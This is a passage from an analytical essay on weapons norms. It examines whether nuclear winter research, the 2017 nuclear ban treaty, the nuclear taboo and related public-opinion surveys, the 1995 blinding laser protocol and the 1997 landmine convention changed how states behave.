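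Soviet testimony is more direct. Soviet scientists ran their own climate models and reached similar results. In a 2000 interview, Mikhail Gorbachev said that knowing about nuclear winter had been "a great stimulus to us" to act. He was recalling his own motives many years later, and he had other reasons to cut arsenals, including a failing economy and the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. Vitalii Tsygichko, a Soviet military analyst, recalled after the Cold War that his colleagues had discussed such climate effects years before the Americans published. If so, the Soviet build-up continued despite that knowledge.

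Treaty limits are also poor evidence that the theory of nuclear winter influenced governments. Sagan estimated that roughly 500 to 2,000 warheads could cause a climatic catastrophe. A government acting on his argument would have tried to get below that threshold, but the START treaty of 1991 allowed each side 6,000 warheads by its counting rules. The theory may have strengthened the resolve of leaders who already wanted fewer weapons, but it doesn't seem to have determined the size of any reduction.

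### The prohibition treaty of 2017

Sagan had addressed the governments that owned nuclear weapons, but from about 2010 campaigners concentrated on governments without them. In April 2010 the president of the ICRC told diplomats in Geneva that no relief organisation could cope with the aftermath of a nuclear explosion. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences in 2013 and 2014 at which doctors, climate scientists and survivors described burns, destroyed hospitals and famine. At earlier disarmament talks, specialists from the nuclear-armed states had dominated discussion of warhead numbers and strategic stability. Countries without warheads had little to contribute to that discussion, but they could describe how a distant nuclear war would affect their food supply.

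The new humanitarian campaign against nuclear weapons used both self-interested and moral arguments. A state whose people might starve because of a nuclear war between other countries has a self-interested reason to want the weapons abolished. The moral argument was that no government may inflict such suffering, whatever the military gain.

The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), which modelled itself on the campaign against landmines, urged governments to negotiate a ban even if the nuclear powers stayed away. Governments did so through the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The campaigner Kawasaki (2026) recounts in *核兵器禁止条約の第1回再検討会議が開かれます* that 122 countries supported the adoption of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in July 2017, and that it came into force in January 2021. It forbids members to develop, test, produce, possess, use or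 threaten to use nuclear weapons.

By the end of November 2026 the treaty had 75 parties and another 26 signatories, together more than half the world's countries, according to a UN report carried by allAfrica (2026). They include South Africa, which once built six nuclear bombs, and Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union conducted more than 450 nuclear tests. But no state has given up a nuclear weapon because of the treaty. South Africa dismantled its bombs around 1990, long before the treaty existed, as its border war ended and apartheid was collapsing.

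The United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all remain outside the ban treaty. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) notes that the countries under American nuclear protection, among them the NATO members, Japan, South Korea and Australia, also remain outside. On the day the treaty was adopted, the United States, Britain and France announced that they did not intend "to sign, ratify or ever become party to it". They said that nuclear deterrence had kept the peace in Europe and North Asia for over 70 years. A humanitarian argument does not answer this claim, because proof that nuclear war would be terrible makes the threat more frightening and, on their view, more effective at preventing war. Critics reply that a single failure of deterrence would be catastrophic.

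Governments that had heard the same testimony about burns and famine made different decisions about the treaty, and comparing similar countries suggests that their alliances mattered more than their values. New Zealand, which has been outside American nuclear protection since the 1980s, joined, while Australia did not. Austria and Ireland, which belong to no military alliance, also joined. The Netherlands attended the negotiations under pressure from its parliament and cast the only vote against the text. Norway hosted the first humanitarian conference but did not join. Sweden voted for the treaty in 2017, decided in 2019 not to sign, and later entered NATO.

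A vote in Spain in September 2026 followed the pattern. The left-wing party Sumar asked the lower house of parliament to support joining the ban. The governing Socialists did not dispute that the weapons were wrong and said they shared the goal of disarmament, but they wanted to move together with their NATO allies. Their abstention defeated the motion, as Público's *La abstención del PSOE impide que el Congreso apruebe la propuesta* (2026) reported.

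The treaty's supporters hope to change this slowly by making the weapons disreputable. So far the nuclear-armed states are spending more, with a combined rise of an estimated 19 per cent in 2025, according to ICAN's *2025 Nuclear Weapons Spending Reaches $119 billion*. In February 2026 the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired. Members of the prohibition treaty held its first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December. According to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026), they adopted a declaration and nine decisions by consensus and agreed on a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it.

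The declaration's language shows how far the argument has moved back towards security. Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) quotes the declaration as attacking "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" and stating that nuclear weapons threaten "the security of every state". The humanitarian case was enough to persuade governments that did not rely on nuclear weapons, but to persuade the others, the treaty's members now have to argue that those governments would be safer without them.

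### Does a taboo explain non-use?

States have built roughly 125,000 nuclear warheads and used two in war. Nuclear powers have accepted stalemate or defeat against enemies without nuclear weapons, including the United States in Korea and Vietnam and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that fear of retaliation cannot explain this record. In her view, people came to see nuclear weapons as abhorrent and different in kind from other weapons. Washington Monthly quotes her as calling this belief "the single most important restraint we have now on nuclear weapons".

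Her best evidence comes from officials who resented the taboo. In March 1953, during the Korean War, President Eisenhower and Dulles agreed at a National Security Council meeting that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would somehow have to be destroyed. They wanted to treat the bomb as an ordinary weapon and regarded moral opinion, especially among allies, as an obstacle. Because they were speaking in private, they had no reason to exaggerate this obstacle. In April 1972 President Nixon told Kissinger he would rather use the nuclear bomb in Vietnam. Kissinger replied that this would be too much, and Nixon asked whether the idea bothered him. Nixon evidently did not find using the bomb unthinkable, which suggests that whatever restrained him was weaker than a taboo in the strict sense.

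Realists answer that each of these decisions had a military explanation. In 1950 the United States had about 300 bombs and wanted to keep them for a war with the Soviet Union, and Korea offered few targets that justified using one. In 1967 scientists advising the Pentagon concluded that nuclear weapons would achieve little against forces scattered in the jungle. They also warned that the Soviet Union or China might supply them to the other side, and that American bases would make much better targets than those forces. Before the Gulf War of 1991, General Colin Powell had his staff work out what it would take to destroy an Iraqi division in the desert with nuclear weapons, and wrote that the result removed any doubt he had that they were impractical.

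These facts weaken the claim that morality alone was responsible. They don't refute Tannenwald, who argues that several restraints worked together. As with gas, the weapons' low utility may be partly a result of the norm. The political scientist T. V. Paul proposes a middle position, a "tradition" of non-use that leaders uphold because breaking it would damage their reputation and encourage others to use the weapons. This tradition rests mostly on self-interest and could end if that interest changed.

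Russia has threatened to use nuclear weapons in its war in Ukraine since 2022 but has not used one, even though it fared badly at first against an enemy without them. Fear of NATO's response could explain this restraint, as could doubts about what a nuclear strike would achieve on a long, dispersed front. Reputational pressure may also have contributed. In November 2022 China's leader, Xi Jinping, on whose support Russia depends, publicly opposed using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. Historians will need Russian records to separate these motives.

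### What Americans say they would accept

Because the archives allow both readings, some researchers began to test the taboo on the public. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), the political scientists Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino showed Americans a fictional news story in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb in a laboratory in Syria. Respondents chose between a conventional and a nuclear strike on the laboratory. Both strikes would kill the same number of civilians. The nuclear strike always had a 90 per cent chance of success, while the conventional strike had a 90, 70 or 45 per cent chance, depending on the respondent's group.

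About 19 per cent preferred the nuclear strike when both were equally likely to work. The figure rose to about 39 per cent in the second group and 51 per cent in the third. People bound by a taboo would refuse a nuclear strike even when it was more likely to work, and many of these respondents did not. *Atomic Aversion* concludes that the public has only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons and judges them largely by their military utility. But almost half the third group still chose a conventional strike that was half as likely to succeed. They may have had moral reasons, or they may have feared fallout and setting a precedent, but their aversion was strong enough to outweigh a large military disadvantage.

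*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) describes a July 2015 survey that gave a representative sample of Americans a harder choice, modelled on President Truman's decision in 1945. In the survey's scenario, Iran attacks an American warship, Congress declares war, and the president must choose between a march on Tehran that would kill 20,000 American soldiers and a nuclear strike on an Iranian city. Sagan and Valentino varied how many civilians the bomb would kill.

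About 60 per cent of respondents approved of a nuclear strike that killed 100,000 civilians. When the toll was 2 million, approval was "still almost 60 percent", Sagan told an audience at Harvard, according to The Harvard Crimson (2017). When asked which option they preferred, about 56 per cent chose the bomb over the invasion at the lower death toll and 48 per cent at the higher, so some people evidently approve of what a president has already done even though they would have chosen otherwise. In a third version, conventional bombing killed 100,000, and 67 per cent preferred it to the invasion, according to a summary from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford. With the number of deaths held constant, making the weapon nuclear reduced support by about 11 percentage points. This difference is a rough measure of the aversion to nuclear weapons as such, and it is small compared with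 the willingness to kill civilians by either method.

Many supporters of the strike also said that Iranians shared the blame for the war because they had not overthrown their government, according to Stanford University's *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017). These respondents seem to have adjusted their moral judgement of the victims to fit their choice. Moral aversion to using nuclear weapons was real in these experiments, but it weakened when the nuclear option promised better results or saved American lives.

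Later studies have qualified the earlier findings without overturning them. Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino found considerable willingness to use nuclear weapons in Britain, France and Israel as well. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated the Iran experiment in 2020 and found that support for bombing civilians fell when the survey prompted people to think about the laws of war. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), which reports experiments with variants of the Iran story since 2019, finds no general human attitude to nuclear use and attributes much of people's response to context and personality. A 2023 survey of 27,250 people in 24 countries, described in *Rethinking the Deterrence-Disarmament Dichotomy*, found that people support the taboo in principle but approve of nuclear strikes in some scenarios.

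*Atomic Arguments and Counter-Arguments* (Sagan and Valentino, 2025) reports an experiment that paired messages for and against nuclear use, as a real debate would. Most had little effect once people had read the reply. The exception was a warning that American use would set a precedent and encourage other countries to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion* reports that this warning significantly reduced support for nuclear use even after a counterargument, while legal and moral arguments had much smaller effects. Like Meselson's case against biological weapons, the warning appeals to what rivals will learn from American conduct. The moral arguments may have had less effect because respondents had heard them before. Valentino and Sagan found that a message works best when it is new to the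 listener.

### From the public to the people who decide

Surveys of the public are weak evidence about why governments have refrained from using nuclear weapons. Respondents decide in a few minutes, and their choices have no real consequences. The scenarios specify how likely each strike is to succeed, which no president knows, and mostly leave out angry allies, later wars and the chance of escalation. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that such scenarios lack real political stakes, and they used Donald Trump's statements about nuclear weapons from the 2016 campaign in their own experiment. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, an article in *International Organization*, calls the survey research theoretically problematic. A norm can also restrain governments through training, military plans and the advice that reaches a leader, none of which a survey of citizens would detect.

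There are fewer studies of elites, and they suggest that elites are more cautious. Reid Pauly (2018) examined records of war games that American officials and military officers played during the Cold War, and found the players much more reluctant to use nuclear weapons than the survey respondents were. Decisions in war games aren't real either, but the players had expert knowledge, argued with colleagues and faced opponents who responded. Their reluctance does not establish a moral motive, because people who understand escalation have more reason to fear it.

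The surveys are better evidence on the narrower question of whether voters would stop a president who wanted to use the bomb. Sagan and Valentino conclude that public opinion is unlikely to be a serious constraint in wartime. Yet officials in the 1950s and 1960s expected outrage from the public and their allies, and they acted on that expectation. It could restrain them even if it was mistaken, as long as nobody tested it.

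## Blinding laser weapons: how the United States changed its position in 1995

In October 1995 several nuclear-armed states agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people, which no army had yet put into general service. These states have kept their nuclear weapons, which they believe they need. The United States had opposed the laser ban until six weeks before the agreement. American officials explained the change to reporters, and campaigners obtained some of the military's internal papers, so the arguments are easier to trace than in most cases. But the fullest accounts come from people who worked for the ban and had reason to emphasise their own influence.

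### Why blinding was hard to condemn

The eye focuses a laser beam onto a tiny spot on the retina, which makes the light about 100,000 times more intense. The beam burns the retina and may burst blood vessels. Human Rights Watch, a New York campaign organisation, reported in *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) that no treatment can reverse the damage. Binoculars and gun sights make the damage worse because they gather more light. Goggles can block a wavelength their makers know about in advance, but a weapon can use several.

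Armies had used other lasers since the 1960s. Rangefinders measure the distance to a target, and designators mark it for a guided bomb or missile. Both can blind anyone who looks into the beam, and Human Rights Watch conceded that no technical test could distinguish them from laser weapons. They differed in what soldiers used them for. The most advanced American laser weapon, the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), attached to an M-16 rifle. It searched for gun sights and night-vision goggles and fired a beam at them. The Army called it a weapon against optical equipment, but acknowledged that it could burn out a human retina from 3,000 feet.

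The moral arguments that worked against other weapons did not suit blinding lasers. A soldier can aim a laser precisely, it leaves nothing behind to injure civilians, and it doesn't kill. Doswald-Beck, who was deputy head of the ICRC's legal division, describes this difficulty in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996). Many officials accepted that armies should protect civilians but found it hard to accept any limit on the injuries soldiers could inflict on one another in battle. They often asked whether it wasn't better to be blind than dead.

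The US Army's chief lawyer had made the same case in a September 1988 memorandum, reproduced in the ICRC's *United States, Memorandum of Law* (1988). The memorandum concluded that injury by laser was more humane than injury by shell fragments, bullets and mines, which also blind people and often kill them. It added that the law had never required that wounds heal when the war ended. It also argued that a ban on deliberate blinding would be inconsistent, because soldiers aiming a laser at an enemy tank could lawfully blind the men riding on it but would commit a crime if they aimed the same beam at a man walking ten metres away.

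Human Rights Watch replied that ordinary weapons permanently disable only about one in ten of the soldiers they injure, whereas a laser weapon would almost always blind for life. It also doubted that lasers would save lives, because a soldier who fired one could not tell from a distance whether it had worked and would probably shoot the blinded man too. Doswald-Beck's article answers the charge of inconsistency. The law already forbids attacks on civilians while accepting that some will die when an army bombs a military target, so it can also forbid deliberate blinding while tolerating accidental blinding.

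Campaigners could point to few victims. In 1990 American military intelligence thought it highly probable that lasers had injured eyes in the Iran–Iraq War, perhaps because Iraqi crews had aimed tank rangefinders at enemy soldiers. A CIA document of June 1997 reported more than 4,000 documented Iranian eye casualties. These reports weaken the common claim that states banned blinding with lasers before anyone had tried it, but the CIA figure came too late to help the campaign.

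### Indifference, and the comparison with gas

Sweden first proposed a ban on blinding lasers in 1973, according to *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (1995) by William Arkin, a military analyst and consultant to Human Rights Watch. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to condemn using lasers to blind soldiers. A few states interested in the weapons objected. Most others had not heard of them and thought they were science fiction. The conference adopted only a general appeal for care in developing new weapons.

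Sweden's moral campaign had no more success at the United Nations over the next two years. The Army argued in its memorandum that these failures were evidence that blinding lasers were lawful, because nobody would need to prohibit something the law already forbade.

The ICRC held four meetings of experts between June 1989 and April 1991 to establish the facts. Specialists in lasers and eye injuries considered whether the weapons were practical and how much damage they would do. Surgeons and psychiatrists compared blindness with other war injuries, because governments kept arguing that it was no worse. At the last meeting, 37 officials from 22 countries, attending in a personal capacity, could not agree on whether existing law already prohibited blinding, but most participants favoured a new rule. Human Rights Watch later pointed out that nobody at any of the meetings had argued that the weapons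 were militarily essential.

France created an opportunity in 1993 by requesting a review of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Governments wanted to discuss landmines, and there was room for a protocol on anything else only because Sweden kept pressing for one. Since the conference was likely to decide by consensus, the ICRC needed to win over the few governments that objected as well as the many that did not care.

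The eight-page brochure *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918 ... Lasers 1990s?*, published in September 1994, had a cover picture of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. It used grafting, linking lasers to a weapon already condemned, and gave the campaign the victims it lacked. The comparison was partly fair, but it understated the harm lasers could do, because most men blinded by mustard gas recovered their sight. Human Rights Watch extended the comparison to states' motives. It argued that even if states had given up gas because they feared retaliation, a weapon too cruel to use on a country's own soldiers was no less cruel when that country used it on others. A general who accepts this argument has to treat fear for his own troops as a moral reason for restraint as well as a military one.

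The ICRC also argued that many armies and armed groups would eventually get portable lasers, because they were small arms. The World Medical Association, the World Blind Union and veterans' organisations joined the campaign. By January 1995, 25 countries had declared support for a protocol.

### From opposition to cancellation

At the preparatory meeting that January, only the American delegation opposed any protocol. Its representative, Michael Matheson, said that the problems a ban would cause for legitimate lasers outweighed "any arguable humanitarian benefits". In February President Clinton wrote to Senator Patrick Leahy and Representative Lane Evans that negotiations on lasers would take time away from those on mines.

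Some in the armed forces were already uneasy. Early in 1995, American troops covering the withdrawal of UN forces from Somalia took three experimental lasers with them. Their commander, Lieutenant General Anthony Zinni, prohibited using the lasers to dazzle or temporarily blind people. Arkin does not give Zinni's reasons but counts the episode among the causes of the Pentagon's later review.

That spring the Chinese state company Norinco offered a "Portable Laser Disturber" for sale at an arms fair in Manila. In a sales leaflet, Norinco advertised the weapon's ability to "injure or dizzy the eyes of an enemy combatant", and it claimed that the weapon could injure the naked eye at two to three kilometres. The leaflet was evidence for the argument that such weapons would spread, and Doswald-Beck thought it helped the campaign because ministries could no longer treat the weapon as a distant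 possibility.

Fear of enemy lasers had previously encouraged the United States to build its own. A Marine Corps document warned that such weapons could permanently blind its troops and stop them from looking towards the enemy, and proposed buying an American laser in response. But an American laser would not stop other countries from buying Chinese ones, and only an agreement to restrict the trade might do so.

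In May, Human Rights Watch (1995) published details of ten American laser weapon programmes, several previously unknown to the public, and called on governments to cancel such work. The report embarrassed the Pentagon, which had been saying that it had no weapons designed mainly to blind people. Doswald-Beck credits the report, the press coverage and further approaches by the ICRC with prompting a high-level study in the Defense Department. In June the European Parliament voted 247 to 3 for a resolution supporting a ban. Most NATO allies also favoured a ban, and by summer the main pressure on the United States was concern for its reputation.

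Members of Congress also applied pressure. On 31 July, prompted by Leahy and Evans, 51 of them wrote to Secretary of Defense William Perry asking for a policy against deliberate blinding. (Human Rights Watch's appendix gives the number of signatories as 48.) Other critics appealed to the country's own interests. That summer, *Laser Warfare's Blinding Effect*, an opinion article in The Christian Science Monitor, warned that the government could care for only 1,000 blinded veterans at a time and already had nearly 1,500 on a waiting list. This argument was partly moral, since it concerned the suffering of soldiers, but readers could accept it without caring whether enemy soldiers were blinded.

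Arkin describes an "intense and often emotional" debate inside the Pentagon that summer. On 1 September Perry announced that the department prohibited lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and would support negotiations to ban their use. Unenhanced vision meant the naked eye, or an eye with ordinary glasses or contact lenses.

Jan Lodal, a deputy undersecretary of defense, explained the decision to the *Washington Post* by saying that, whether or not blinding was legal, it was "something that many people were uncomfortable with", and that the Pentagon could find "no ascertainable military requirements" for it. Perry had found little support among senior officers for blinding as either a useful or an appropriate method of war. These were public statements, but they are more believable than most, because a government seeking only moral credit would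 have had no reason to mention that its officers didn't want the weapon.

Probably neither part of Lodal's explanation would have been enough alone. The lasers had been of doubtful value for years. By some estimates the United States had spent more than $400 million on them over two decades without fully fielding a single system. As late as July 1995 the Army admitted that it had not worked out tactics for using them, yet it was still preparing to buy more. Discomfort with the weapons wasn't new either. In 1987 American officials condemned the possibility of Soviet blinding lasers, but a year later the Army's lawyers found that American ones would be lawful.

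In 1995, publicity and the approaching conference forced senior civilians to decide. Because the weapons had little military utility, they could easily give way to an objection they might otherwise have resisted. The Pentagon changed its policy without accepting that blinding caused unnecessary suffering, and Lodal's phrase "whether legal or not" left the legal argument unsettled. A reader's letter about a March 1997 article, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Dont hinder development of laser countermeasures*, maintained that the 1988 memorandum was still the American position.

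The Army did not think the new policy affected its rifle laser, the LCMS. A spokesman quoted in the Roanoke Times' *Laser Gun Blinds, Is Forbidden* (1995) said the LCMS could blind a person looking through a gun sight, but that its purpose was to disable the sight. Human Rights Watch suspected that Perry's officials had worded the policy to protect the laser. But on 5 October, Deputy Secretary John White ordered the Army to stop the programme. According to the Roanoke Times' *Army Halts Work on Lasers That Blind* (1995), General Ronald Griffith, the Army's vice chief of staff, obeyed but protested in writing that the weapon was "fully consistent" with Pentagon policy and the law of war.

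The Pentagon announced the cancellation a week later. Its spokesman, Kenneth Bacon, said Perry wanted the United States to take a leading role at the conference under way in Vienna and hoped to stop a dangerous new weapon from spreading. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Laser-Gun That Blinds Ruled Out*, Bacon added that civilian officials thought the weapon had little real value and was so heavy that a soldier carrying it could carry nothing else. The same article described the Pentagon as "bowing to protests from human rights groups". These explanations include reputation, fear of spread and lack of military need, and it isn't possible to say how much each counted.

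### What the protocol banned and what armies kept

The Vienna conference adopted the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons on 13 October 1995, after failing to agree on mines. The protocol bans states from using laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, whether blinding is the weapon's only combat function or one of several. It also bans them from transferring such weapons to anyone. Austria had pressed for the ban on transfers, arguing that a member might otherwise supply the weapons to a state outside the agreement, which could then use them.

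The words about combat functions resulted from a disagreement over the American draft, which prohibited only weapons "specifically designed" to blind. The French delegation took "specifically" to mean "exclusively", which would have exempted any weapon with a second purpose. The American delegation said it intended to cover weapons for which blinding was only one function, and the ICRC persuaded the negotiators to write that into the text. Reluctant states therefore lost at least one argument, even though each had a veto.

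The protocol protected the lasers that militaries relied on. The original draft had prohibited using any laser beam to blind people as a method of warfare. Britain and the United States feared that soldiers could then face war crimes charges if a rangefinder accidentally blinded someone. Germany replied that the conference should worry about the victims and not about potential war criminals. The final text requires governments to train their forces and take "all feasible precautions" against permanent blindness. Blinding as an incidental effect of a legitimate military laser remains lawful.

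On the evening of 3 October a small group of delegations extended this exemption to lasers "used against optical equipment". A laser beam can damage an electronic camera without reaching anyone's eyes, but it passes through binoculars and blinds the person holding them. Doswald-Beck argues that nobody could reasonably call such an injury incidental, so the exemption should not cover it. Campaigners in Vienna feared that armies would read the exemption differently and that the ban would then hardly restrict them.

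Armies also kept dazzlers, which are lasers intended to blind only temporarily. The protocol does not ban making or storing the prohibited weapons. Ten states wanted to ban production, but four objected that this would require inspections. Members therefore have no treaty right to check what others are building, and reciprocity depends on what they can see in battle or on the market.

Even the definition of blindness reflected the interests of states with laser programmes. An eye specialist whom the ICRC brought to Vienna explained that the standard test measures how blurred a person's vision is, whereas a laser destroys parts of the retina. Several delegations still insisted on a numerical limit so that they could tell when someone had broken the rule, and one said that its weapons designers needed the figure too.

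Within weeks, an Army lawyer tried to narrow the ban, arguing in a memorandum of 1 November 1995 that states had meant to prohibit only the mass blinding of soldiers, not the blinding of individuals. Ann Peters, who had attended the conference for Human Rights Watch, reports in *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) that Perry rejected this reading the following May and confirmed that the ban protected individual soldiers. Her account shows how much the protocol's meaning still depended on the civilians who had changed the policy.

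### Did the ban cost anything?

The United States gave up a weapon it was about to build. The Army had awarded a production contract for the LCMS on 31 August, one day before Perry announced his policy. The contract is evidence against the argument that states gave up nothing. That argument has some basis, since Human Rights Watch had recommended the ban partly because armies did not yet depend on the weapons.

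The sources disagree about the size of the contract. The Roanoke Times and Arkin give $12 million for 20 weapons. Human Rights Watch, which interviewed Pentagon officials, gives $16.8 million for 50 weapons and 25 training units. The Spokesman-Review reported that the Army had already spent $23 million and planned to spend another $17 million, which is close to the Human Rights Watch figure. The smaller order may have been a first batch, though none of the accounts explains the difference. Estimates for the whole programme ranged from $250 million to $275 million, and the Army hoped to buy about 2,500 weapons.

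These sums were small for a department that spent more than $250 billion a year, and the manufacturer had not built any of the weapons. The cancellation is still evidence against the claim that the ban was only a gesture. The Army wanted the laser, and a narrow reading of both Perry's policy and the protocol would have allowed it, but civilian leaders stopped it on the day that delegates in Vienna accepted the final wording. Reputational pressure explains this better than military judgement alone, because any objection to the LCMS's weight in October would also have applied when the Army signed the contract.

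The sceptic is right about the most important lasers. Perry's announcement called laser systems "absolutely vital to our modern military", and neither the policy nor the protocol banned rangefinders or designators. The United States gave up a marginal weapon after making sure that the ban would not affect its valuable ones.

China's motives are harder to assess. The government had given no opinion on a laser ban before the conference, but at the first session its representative agreed to negotiate. He later complained that a German draft was too weak. In 1996 Doswald-Beck saw signs that Norinco had withdrawn its laser from the market. No internal Chinese records are available to show whether the government objected to blinding, wanted to avoid criticism or had found few buyers.

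### The ban since 1998

The protocol took effect on 30 July 1998. China, Russia, Britain and France accepted it within a few years, and the United States followed in January 2009. There seems to be no well-documented case since 1995 of an army using a purpose-built laser to blind enemy soldiers on a large scale. Campaigners against autonomous weapons therefore cite the protocol as proof that states can ban a weapon before it is used.

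The day before the protocol took effect, Human Rights Watch warned that the Pentagon's new dazzling lasers might be "blinding laser weapons in disguise", since some appeared to be modified versions of weapons it had cancelled. A beam bright enough to dazzle someone at a distance may blind someone closer. American troops later used dazzlers to warn drivers at checkpoints in Iraq, and accidents injured the eyes of some of their own soldiers.

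States have also pointed lasers at one another's crews in peacetime. In 2018 the United States accused Chinese personnel in Djibouti of causing minor eye injuries to two American airmen, which China denied. In 2023 the Philippines said a Chinese coastguard ship had temporarily blinded some of its sailors, and China replied that its coastguard had used harmless devices to measure distance. In November 2025 Britain accused a Russian ship of aiming lasers at military pilots. Temporary blinding does not violate the protocol, so these incidents show the limits of the agreement more than a failure to keep it.

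The ban has not yet had to restrain an army that badly wanted to blind people. A soldier who can aim a laser at an enemy's eyes can usually shoot him instead, and the spread of drones has shifted military interest towards lasers that destroy cameras and aircraft, which the protocol allows. Realists would therefore expect the good record of compliance so far, and we can't infer from it whether revulsion would still restrain armies if deliberate blinding helped them win battles.

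## Antipersonnel mines: the 1997 ban and the withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

An antipersonnel mine is a small explosive charge that goes off when a person steps on it or catches its tripwire. Unlike blinding lasers, these mines were standard equipment in almost every army and had been laid in huge numbers since the Second World War. In December 1997 more than 120 states signed the Ottawa Convention, agreeing to give them up completely. The convention is probably the best evidence that a moral campaign can get armies to give up a weapon they already use. Five members near Russia have since left, so we can also see how the norm fared once governments began to fear invasion.

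### How the campaign worked

Six organisations, among them Human Rights Watch and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. By 1999 it had more than 1,400 member groups in some 90 countries, according to Rutherford's *The Evolving Arms Control Agenda* (2000). Richard Price's 1998 study of the campaign describes four techniques: spreading information, building networks, grafting the new norm onto established ones, and making states justify themselves in public.

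Campaigners needed to spread information because few officials had thought about mines. As late as 1994 every government accepted that mines were legal. The campaign supplied simple figures, many from the US State Department and the United Nations: 84 million uncleared mines in 64 countries, 2,000 victims a month, and a weapon that cost $3 to buy and up to $1,000 to remove. Newspapers printed the numbers beside photographs of children who had lost legs. Some of the figures were too high, and by 1998 the State Department had reduced its estimate to between 59 and 69 million. The exaggeration doesn't seem to have hurt the campaign, perhaps because surgeons were reporting real injuries and no government wanted to argue about the numbers.

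The network connected surgeons, mine clearers and war veterans with sympathetic politicians and diplomats. Belgium's parliament passed the first national ban in March 1995. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, treated campaigners as partners, and his officials planned strategy with them. Celebrities also helped the campaign. When Diana, Princess of Wales, visited a minefield in Angola in January 1997, a junior British defence minister called her a "loose cannon", and the quarrel gave the issue more publicity than the visit alone would have.

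Grafting a ban onto existing rules was easier for mines than for lasers, because mines plainly violated two rules that armies already accepted. A mine injures soldiers and farmers alike, and it may stay active for decades after a war. It also arguably causes unnecessary suffering. The ICRC's *Anti-personnel Landmines Friend or Foe?* (1996) compares a Canadian mine containing 9.4 grams of explosive, enough to put a soldier out of action, with a common Soviet model containing 240 grams. It also states that mines, an ordinary army weapon, had probably killed and injured more people in 50 years than the far more notorious nuclear and chemical weapons combined.

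Campaigners shifted the burden of proof to governments by making them justify their need for mines. In January 1994 the ICRC assembled military experts from various countries, who agreed unanimously that the mine was a legitimate weapon with no viable alternative and blamed irregular fighters for the casualties. Governments repeated these claims at the review of the CCW in 1995 and 1996, but the ICRC noticed that they seldom offered evidence. Campaigners demanded evidence in front of journalists and circulated lists of the governments that supported a ban. Officials who had never had to explain why their armies needed mines now had to do so publicly, often with amputees present.

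The CCW review ended in May 1996 with tighter limits on mines but no ban, since any state could block one. That October, Canada invited governments that favoured a ban to Ottawa, and Axworthy startled them by asking them to return in December 1997 to sign a treaty. Delegates negotiated the text in Oslo under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote, so no state that held mines had a veto.

Members of the Ottawa Convention must immediately stop using, making, storing and transferring antipersonnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear the mined land they control, according to Landmine Monitor (2025), the campaign's annual survey. The convention forbids reservations, and members must comply whatever an enemy does. They may keep antitank mines and directional charges that a soldier fires by remote control. These exemptions made the ban easier for armies to accept.

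### Did mines work?

Moral arguments had not persuaded defence ministries, so the campaign also challenged the belief that mines were useful. The ICRC had called for a total ban in February 1994 and found that the main obstacle was the supposed military value of mines. It therefore commissioned a study, apparently the first to be published, of whether mines had worked in past wars.

Brigadier Patrick Blagden, a retired British engineer who had advised the UN on mine clearance, wrote most of it. He reviewed 26 conflicts since 1940, examining whether soldiers had laid, marked and recorded their mines as law and doctrine required, and what the mines had achieved. In February 1996 Blagden and seven other serving and retired officers, each from a different country, met in Geneva to discuss the draft and agree on conclusions.

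The study found no conflict in which antipersonnel mines had played a major part in the outcome. Iraq laid an estimated nine million mines of all kinds to defend Kuwait in 1990–91, but an American division that expected to take 18 hours to break through the Iraqi positions did it in two. In Korea, Chinese infantry walked through minefields and accepted the losses. An Indian general estimated that well-trained troops attacking across minefields in the India-Pakistan wars had lost only 1 to 3 per cent of their men. Mines also killed the soldiers who laid them and stopped armies from moving freely. Hardly any army had properly marked and recorded its minefields during a war, which undermined the argument that responsible states could go on using mines safely.

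These findings warrant caution. The ICRC had already decided that mines had little military value when it commissioned the work, and Blagden had no access to classified records. Australia's defence minister objected to the account of his country's minefields in Vietnam, saying that its engineers had scrupulously fenced, marked and recorded them. Later editions include his letter. By August 1997, 55 officers from 19 countries had endorsed the conclusions, but most were retired, and none came from the United States, Russia, China or either of the Koreas.

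A bigger problem is the standard the study applied, because very few weapons decide a war by themselves and generals value mines mostly for causing delay. Roy and Friesen (1999), in *Historical Uses of Antipersonnel Landmines*, a research note for Canada's defence department, covered many of the same wars and reached a more favourable view of mines. They agreed that mines did not win wars and that a determined attacker could get through them. But they found that mines had made movement difficult for small units and affected the pace of operations, and they noted that fear of mines has effects that casualty figures don't capture. In Vietnam, mines and booby traps caused up to 11 per cent of American combat deaths. Even so, Roy and Friesen thought a combination of other weapons could do the same job at least as well.

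A 1994 study by the Institute for Defense Analyses is harder to dismiss, because the Pentagon commissioned it and wanted to keep mines. It concluded that antipersonnel mines were much less useful than antitank mines, and that they would be too valuable to give up only under the demanding assumption that attackers in future wars would get close, leave their vehicles and fight on foot. The study suggests that most armies could manage without antipersonnel mines, which was enough for the campaign's case, though it doesn't show that the mines were worthless.

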